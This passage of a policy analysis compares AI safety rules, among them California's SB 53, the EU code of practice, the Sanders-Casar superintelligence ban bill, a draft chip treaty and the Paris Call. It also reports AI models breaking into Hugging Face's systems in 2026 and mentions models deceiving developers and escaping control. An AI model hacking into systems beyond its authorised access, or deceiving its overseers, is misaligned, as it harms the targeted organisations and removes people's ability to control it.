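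These signatures are some evidence against the claim that competitors reject demanding rules. The code required more than most frameworks contained at the time, and most of Meta's main rivals signed it. They may have signed because refusing would not have freed them from the law, or because they expected to set a lenient test of acceptable risk. Mistral signed the code after failing to publish the framework it had promised in Seoul. It now has to write one if its models are powerful enough for the safety chapter to apply.

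### Laws that companies can edit

If the law requires a company to follow its own policy, the company can comply by weakening the policy. SB 53 allows this as long as the company publishes any significant change, with a justification, within 30 days. Anthropic published its new policy and its reasons on the day it removed its promise to pause, so SB 53 would not have prevented the change even if that policy had been its legal framework.

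Williams and Freund note that Anthropic keeps a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties. This lets a company set ambitious goals in another document without risking a fine for missing them, but the law may then not enforce the promises the public knows best.

California's law gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises to stop nation-states from stealing its models, and another promises "appropriate" security. If a nation-state steals models from both, California can fine the first because it has clearly broken its framework, while the second may not have broken its own. Many frameworks already use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause.

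The worry that these laws will freeze a low standard is more convincing for California than for Europe. California's technology department must suggest updates each year, but only to the definitions of which models and companies the law covers. New York's new oversight office can write rules, including further reporting requirements. In Europe, signatories must keep their frameworks "at least state-of-the-art" and review them at least once a year after releasing a model.

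If "state-of-the-art" meant the best existing practice in each area, it would require a score of 54% on the scale above, three times the median. A company that improved its framework would then raise the standard for its rivals. But the standard could fall if the leading companies all weakened the same promise, as several did with the promise to pause. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the EU to review the text regularly, for example every two years. This would make the standard depend less on what companies do.

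### What a fine can deter

California's penalties are small compared with the rewards of getting ahead. In the earlier calculation from Gan's model, with an illustrative prize of $1 trillion, a 25-day delay would cost OpenAI about $14 billion, or 14,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the largest EU fine would be $1.5 billion, enough to matter but only about a tenth of the cost of the delay.

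A fine may hurt more than its size suggests, because a court's finding that a company broke its own safety policy could damage its reputation or help people who sue it. These consequences are probably enough to get companies to publish documents on time, but are unlikely to make a company accept a long delay that its rivals avoid.

### The first year of SB 53

In the disputes of February 2026 over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and Google's reasoning mode, both companies argued that they had followed their policies. Before SB 53, nobody could overrule a company's reading of its own promise, but California's attorney general can now ask a court to do so. The state doesn't appear to have sued either company.

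The law didn't cover the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and its author, state senator Scott Wiener, regards that as a mistake, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law probably didn't apply because it defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model or loss of control over one counts only if somebody is injured or killed. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer can also count, but not in a test designed to bring out that behavior.

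In August, OpenAI called for California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It had opposed the law a year earlier (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). By August, OpenAI had adopted stricter rules for itself, so a stronger law would have cost it less than before and might have imposed similar costs on its rivals.

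California's experience gives some support for starting with a modest law. The state already had a law to amend, and OpenAI, which had fought that law, now wanted it strengthened. But OpenAI changed its position after an accident, while the members of the Montreal Protocol tightened their rules through regular meetings. Relying on accidents to prompt stronger rules is dangerous if the first serious one could be a catastrophe.

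Official evidence on compliance will remain limited for some time. California's first yearly summary of incident reports is due from January 2027 and will be anonymous, so the public may not learn which company reported what. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI policy elsewhere in the country and abroad. Congress could override the state laws, as the White House has urged.

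Europe has even less of an enforcement record, because the Commission's power to fine these developers was not due to begin until August 2026. The Commission may also have limited capacity to check their work. When the code came out, the experts who led the drafting urged the EU to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and change its hiring rules so it could compete for technical experts.

### Anthropic's forced withdrawal

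The US government has also shown that it can impose much stricter rules. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

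Anthropic restored the models on July 1, after 19 days in which its rivals could keep selling their best models. The order therefore required much more of Anthropic than SB 53 requires of anyone. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Developers will evidently accept a costly restriction, even one that applies to them alone, if a government has the power to impose it.

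The episode is weaker evidence that a strict safety rule would work. Developers can't prepare for a standard they haven't seen, and in November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. An official could also use the same power to punish a company for political reasons or to spare a favored one. The export controls stopped a release without a public rule that other companies could follow. SB 53 sets companies' obligations in advance but can't stop a dangerous release.

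### A standards body that could raise the bar

The US-led testing body that Demis Hassabis proposed in July 2026 might combine the two. He said testing had to be "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous", according to Rubio-Licht.

Such a body could tighten its rules in steps. It might begin with tests the leading developers already run, so few would have reason to refuse. It could then add harder tests and raise the passing score as methods improved, without waiting for a new law each time. A company could not lower the standard by editing its own policy. But if the companies funded the body and supplied most of its experts, they might keep the tests easy.

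The body would also need the power to keep models that fail its tests off the market. Without it, Rubio-Licht argues, the tests would be largely symbolic. The stockbrokers' authority that Hassabis used as his template has such power because US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it, and it can expel them. If membership of an AI body were voluntary, a developer could leave as soon as a test was likely to delay its next model.

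Congress could supply part of that power by passing the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require frontier developers to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI supports the proposal, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has also called for AI companies to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". Such access would let evaluators see much better whether companies follow their policies, but someone would still need to act on what they find.

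Foreign developers would be harder to regulate. Elon Musk has suggested that the leading American developers and three or four Chinese ones test each other's models before release. An American body could keep an untested Chinese model off the US market if Congress gave it that power, but it could not stop a Chinese company from training the model or using it in China.

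## Proposals to ban superintelligence and narrower agreements between states

In the autumn of 2026, politicians put forward some of the strictest and mildest AI rules so far. Two members of Congress proposed prison sentences for people who build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at almost everything. Less than seven weeks later, a group of governments and companies signed a declaration in Paris that set no limit on risk. We can't yet know whether anyone will obey either kind of rule, but we can compare what they demand, who supports them and whether others could detect a breach.

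### What the American bill would ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* on September 3, 2026, and introduced it later that month. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying such systems. Companies that did so would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

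The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit their plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence would also forbid developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). These traits include being able to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, deceiving people, and helping to design biological weapons. The sponsors said in September that current models can hack into computers and automate research, so the bill would probably outlaw the leading models already in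 use.

American companies would probably obey such a law. Anthropic withdrew its best models in June when the Commerce Department ordered it to, and this bill carries much harsher penalties. Getting Congress to pass it would be harder. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump told the United Nations the same week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

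### A treaty that limits chips

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that a ban has to apply everywhere, because a superintelligence built in Iceland would be as dangerous to Americans as one built at home. He wants states to gather the specialized chips that train and run large AI models into a limited number of data centers and allow their use only under international supervision.

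The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 in 2022 took about 20 times the treaty's limit. Any cluster more powerful than about 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. The treaty would also ban research that makes AI training much more efficient, because it would let developers do more with fewer chips. The institute conceded that the political will for the treaty did not yet exist.

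Yudkowsky would have the treaty's members destroy an unsupervised data center with conventional weapons if diplomacy failed, even if the country that built it had nuclear weapons. He wants them to say so in advance, because wars have started when one government misjudged what another would fight over. This fits the argument that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement, but it also makes the treaty harder to join, because a government would have to accept both limits on its own AI industry and the risk of a war to enforce the treaty.

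Some kind of ban has wider support than this treaty does. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. But agreeing on specific terms, such as how many chips each country may run without supervision, is harder than signing a statement of principle.

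### What the Paris Call commits its signers to

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call on November 9, 2026. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. That count omits Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and adds the developer Sakana AI.

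The firmest promises are that developers will disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks, and will build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training. The signers also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format.

Other promises are weaker. Developers will support independent testing, but the declaration qualifies this twice, with "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices". They promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognized, which requires little where none exist. On incident reports, the signers only recognize the value of sharing information and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth.

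Some of this was already standard practice for the leading signers. OpenAI and Anthropic publish safety evaluations, and OpenAI described its central stop system nine days after the signing. The declaration may require more of smaller signers, such as the image company Black Forest Labs.

The Paris Call's modest terms did not attract the most important competitors. The United States and China did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI appear on neither list of companies, although all four had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier. Signing would have required little of them, so the demands probably weren't the main obstacle. Trump's opposition to international control of AI is a likelier explanation for the American government's absence, and a weaker text would not have removed that opposition.

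### American and Chinese statements on human control

The United States and China have mostly dealt with the subject bilaterally. After a summit in September 2026, they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

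Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that neither government had put this in a written statement after the talks. In that respect, this agreement is weaker than the one between Xi and President Biden in November 2024, when both governments' written accounts affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

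Even a written promise of human control would be hard to check. If an officer approves a target two seconds after a computer suggests it, a human is involved in the decision, but an outsider can't tell whether the officer had any real choice. The promise would also commit both governments to something they already want, since neither gains by losing control of its own weapons. The incident channel may be more useful, because each side will know whether the other uses it.

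On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He plans to pursue it during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Three weeks earlier, on the day of the Paris Call, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) had reported that Britain planned to take AI norms to the G20.

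The G20 includes the United States and China, so Britain would at least be negotiating with the states that matter most. But the G20 works by consensus, and its declarations aren't legally binding. The weakest limits on landmines came from talks that required every state to agree, and the Manchester Compact could end up just as weak.

| Proposal | Main demand | Who is missing | Could outsiders notice a breach? |
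|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No superintelligence or precursor traits, and a pause until rules exist | Congress has not passed it | An agency could inspect, but would have to interpret broad definitions |
| Draft chip treaty | A cap on training and supervision of all large clusters | No state has adopted it | Yes for large data centers, much less for small clusters and research |
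| Paris Call | Disclosure, shutdown mechanisms and shared test results | US, China, Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI | Yes if a company publishes nothing, no if its shutdown mechanism doesn't work |
| US and Chinese statements | Human control of AI | Every other state | Hardly |
| Manchester Compact | Human oversight, disclosure and independent checks | Nobody has signed, because there is no agreed text | Depends on the text |

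### Does a partial rule reduce the danger?

People who want a ban and people who want gradual progress disagree about how much partial efforts reduce risk, and often about politics as well. Yudkowsky argues that slowing AI research by 5% would not save 5% of the people whom superintelligence would otherwise kill, because everyone would still die, slightly later. Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky looks for many smaller steps that each reduce the risk somewhat, and rejects the idea that the world must either adopt dramatically better safety measures or face near-certain disaster.

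An invented example shows how much depends on this. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is

$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,s-c}}$$

where *s* is the amount of safety effort and *c* is how hard the problem is. When the effort equals the difficulty, the risk is 50%. Companies now make 2 units of effort. A modest rule would raise this to 4, and a strict rule would raise it to 10.

| | Hard problem (*c* = 8) | Easier problem (*c* = 3) |
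|---|---|---|
| Risk with no rule | 99.8% | 73.1% |
| Risk with the modest rule | 98.2% | 26.9% |
| Risk with the strict rule | 11.9% | 0.1% |
| Chance of adoption at which the strict rule is as good as a certain modest one | 1.8% | 63% |

If the problem is hard, the modest rule achieves almost nothing, so the strict rule is the better bet even with only a 2% chance of adoption. If the problem is easier, the modest rule achieves most of what is possible, so the strict rule needs about a 63% chance of adoption to be the better bet. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view of the danger can therefore agree that a ban is very unlikely and still think it is right to ask for one. Political evidence alone can't settle the argument, because we don't know which case is closer to the truth.

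The example assumes that advocates must choose one rule and that a modest rule only reduces risk directly. A modest rule could also give governments inspectors, legal powers and better evidence, which would make a strict rule easier to adopt later.

### Whether a ban is easier to check

Yudkowsky wants a line "drawn sharply and conservatively", because nobody knows how much further AI can advance before it becomes uncontrollable. A sharp line also makes breaches easier to recognize, as with the ban on poison gas. Under the chip treaty, any large cluster outside a supervised data center would be a breach, whatever its owner said it was for, but two honest inspectors could disagree about whether a company's independent testing was "appropriate".

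The American bill is also a ban, but it doesn't have this advantage. It forbids an outcome, and a company can't be sure before training a model how capable it will be. Someone would then have to decide whether the model matched human performance across a "broad range" of tasks. Gary Marcus, a scientist and writer who has called for stronger AI regulation, opposes the bill in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), partly because he considers it naive about how hard AI systems are to measure and fears that its wording would let authoritarian officials manipulate the rules.

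The chip treaty would be clear about hardware, but checking how the chips were used would require inspections that rival states may refuse. The research ban would be even harder to check, because a small team can work on a better training method without building anything visible from space. So a ban is easier to check than a graded rule only if it applies to something outsiders can count.

### Whether strict demands create political will

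Oliver Habryka, who criticized Anthropic for dropping its promise to pause, thinks AI safety advocates made a strategic mistake in 2023. He and others wanted to tell policymakers that AI was already advancing too fast and that governments should limit the computing power companies could use. Most of the movement's money and talent, about 60% by his rough estimate, went instead into testing models and writing commitments to act if the tests found danger. Habryka argues that governments have since been less interested in these conditional rules than in direct limits.

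Habryka would have supported a short pause mainly because it would have made later pauses more likely. He didn't think it would have been useful on its own. On this view, a strict demand can be worth making even if the first version achieves little, because it gets people used to the idea.

Karnofsky drew the opposite lesson. He agreed in early 2026 that political will for slowing AI had fallen well short of his hopes, but he had seen "roughly no" appetite for an immediate pause. He also warned that safety advocates may provoke a backlash and lose credibility if they demand measures that impose large burdens for small benefits.

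One reader replied to Karnofsky that developers are partly responsible for political will, since more people would believe a pause was possible and desirable if Anthropic's chief executive said so publicly. This is a fair point about companies with a large audience, because they weaken political will for a pause when they call it unrealistic.

Opinion polls from 2026 support Habryka's view more than Karnofsky's. In October, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). But neither question was about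 whether people would support a ban, or what they would give up for one.

Voters have also supported actual restrictions. In November they sided against data centers in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures CNBC counted, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). But opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water and pollution, so the votes are weaker evidence of support for restricting superintelligence than they seem. Yudkowsky argues that keeping a data center out of one state won't stop superintelligence, because companies will build it elsewhere.

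Legislation so far supports Karnofsky's view. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws about safety frameworks and transparency, and Europe's code of practice tells companies to proceed only if they find the risks acceptable. Habryka thought governments had little interest in conditional rules like Europe's. No government appears to have capped the size of training runs, and Congress has passed neither the ban nor the moratorium on new data centers that Sanders introduced in March in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

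Still, Karnofsky wrote of "roughly no" appetite in February, before Sanders had introduced either bill, and by the end of the year that description was too strong. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) observed that even if the ban did not pass, it showed that Sanders saw an audience for much more aggressive policies.

It is hard to say how much advocates contributed to this change. The announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, prominently mentions the summer's break-ins by AI models. Governments have often acted on a dangerous technology only after seeing the harm it can do, and these incidents may have persuaded more people than years of argument had. But the moratorium bill came before the break-ins, so at least some politicians were willing to propose strict rules without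 an accident.

The announcement also quotes the companies' promises to halt development and says the bill would hold them to those promises. Anthropic had dropped its promise by then, but the sponsors could still use it, so a strict promise can be politically useful even after a company abandons it. The announcement's claim that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to back up these promises was less fair, since OpenAI had disclosed a two-week training pause 16 days earlier.

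### Has overreach caused a backlash?

The bill drew immediate criticism. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake". Reason objected that the criminal penalties would apply to reckless as well as intentional violations. Both favor light regulation and would probably have opposed a milder bill too, so their criticism is weak evidence of a backlash.

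The bill's loss of likely allies is better evidence. Marcus wants an AI agency and is open to a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, but he opposes a permanent ban by one country because he thinks it would guarantee that the United States fell behind. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". A bill without the permanent ban or the long list of forbidden traits might have won over both men.

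These critics still proposed demanding alternatives. Marcus recommended wording from Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, under which developers could build more powerful general systems only after showing an independent authority, with high assurance, that they could control them. Steinhauser had called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi. Both ideas go much further than the Paris Call. The critics may have held these views already, so the bill can't be credited with them, but its strictness clearly didn't drive the critics toward weak rules.

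There is also little sign that the proposed ban prevented a narrower agreement. Six companies signed the White House accord less than a week after the full bill came out. Strict demands could still damage later negotiations, especially if opponents use them to portray every AI rule as a step toward a ban.

The danger of excluding important states is more serious. The US government currently rejects a ban, and China is unlikely to accept one that its rival rejects. Sanders compared the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear talks with Mikhail Gorbachev, but those talks succeeded only after both governments wanted a deal. Representative Ro Khanna's proposal for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards" is less demanding and may have a better chance. Its inspections could also provide some of the verification that a stricter treaty would need.

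### Asking for both

Advocates can state the full standard and still accept a weaker rule. Casar has begun to do this. In November he called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design better AI systems, and said it might attract some Republicans. The bill would cover less than the full ban but wouldn't necessarily be easier for developers to obey, since automating research is one of the main ways they hope to get ahead.

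Yudkowsky gives an example of how a strict demand can improve a weaker rule. When supporters of a moratorium on American data centers asked for his opinion, he told them that AI could take someone's job, or kill them, just as easily from a data center abroad. They later added a ban on exporting advanced chips to countries without similar rules. He thinks his comment plausibly had some effect, though only the bill's drafters could confirm that. Like the trade restrictions in the ozone treaty, the export ban gives other countries a reason to adopt the rule.

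Karnofsky also supports asking for both, though more cautiously. He wants Anthropic to keep recommending stricter rules for the whole industry than it promises to follow alone, partly so that governments have a standard ready if political will grows. Another of his readers compared this to preaching veganism while eating meat. The comparison is a little unfair, because one developer's restraint achieves less when its rivals carry on. But a company that profits while the stricter rule is delayed will have trouble persuading people that it wants the rule.

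*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes two statements of conditional support from early 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries would pause too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Such statements require nothing of the companies until the condition is met. They would mean more if each company named the text it would sign and the checks it would accept.

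A weaker agreement can also hinder a stronger one. Politicians may treat it as proof that they have dealt with the problem, and a weak federal law could override stricter state laws. To avoid this, a modest agreement could state that it doesn't make advanced AI safe, set a date for considering stricter limits and leave its members free to go further. The Paris Call sets no such date, but the Manchester Compact could still include one because its terms are not settled.
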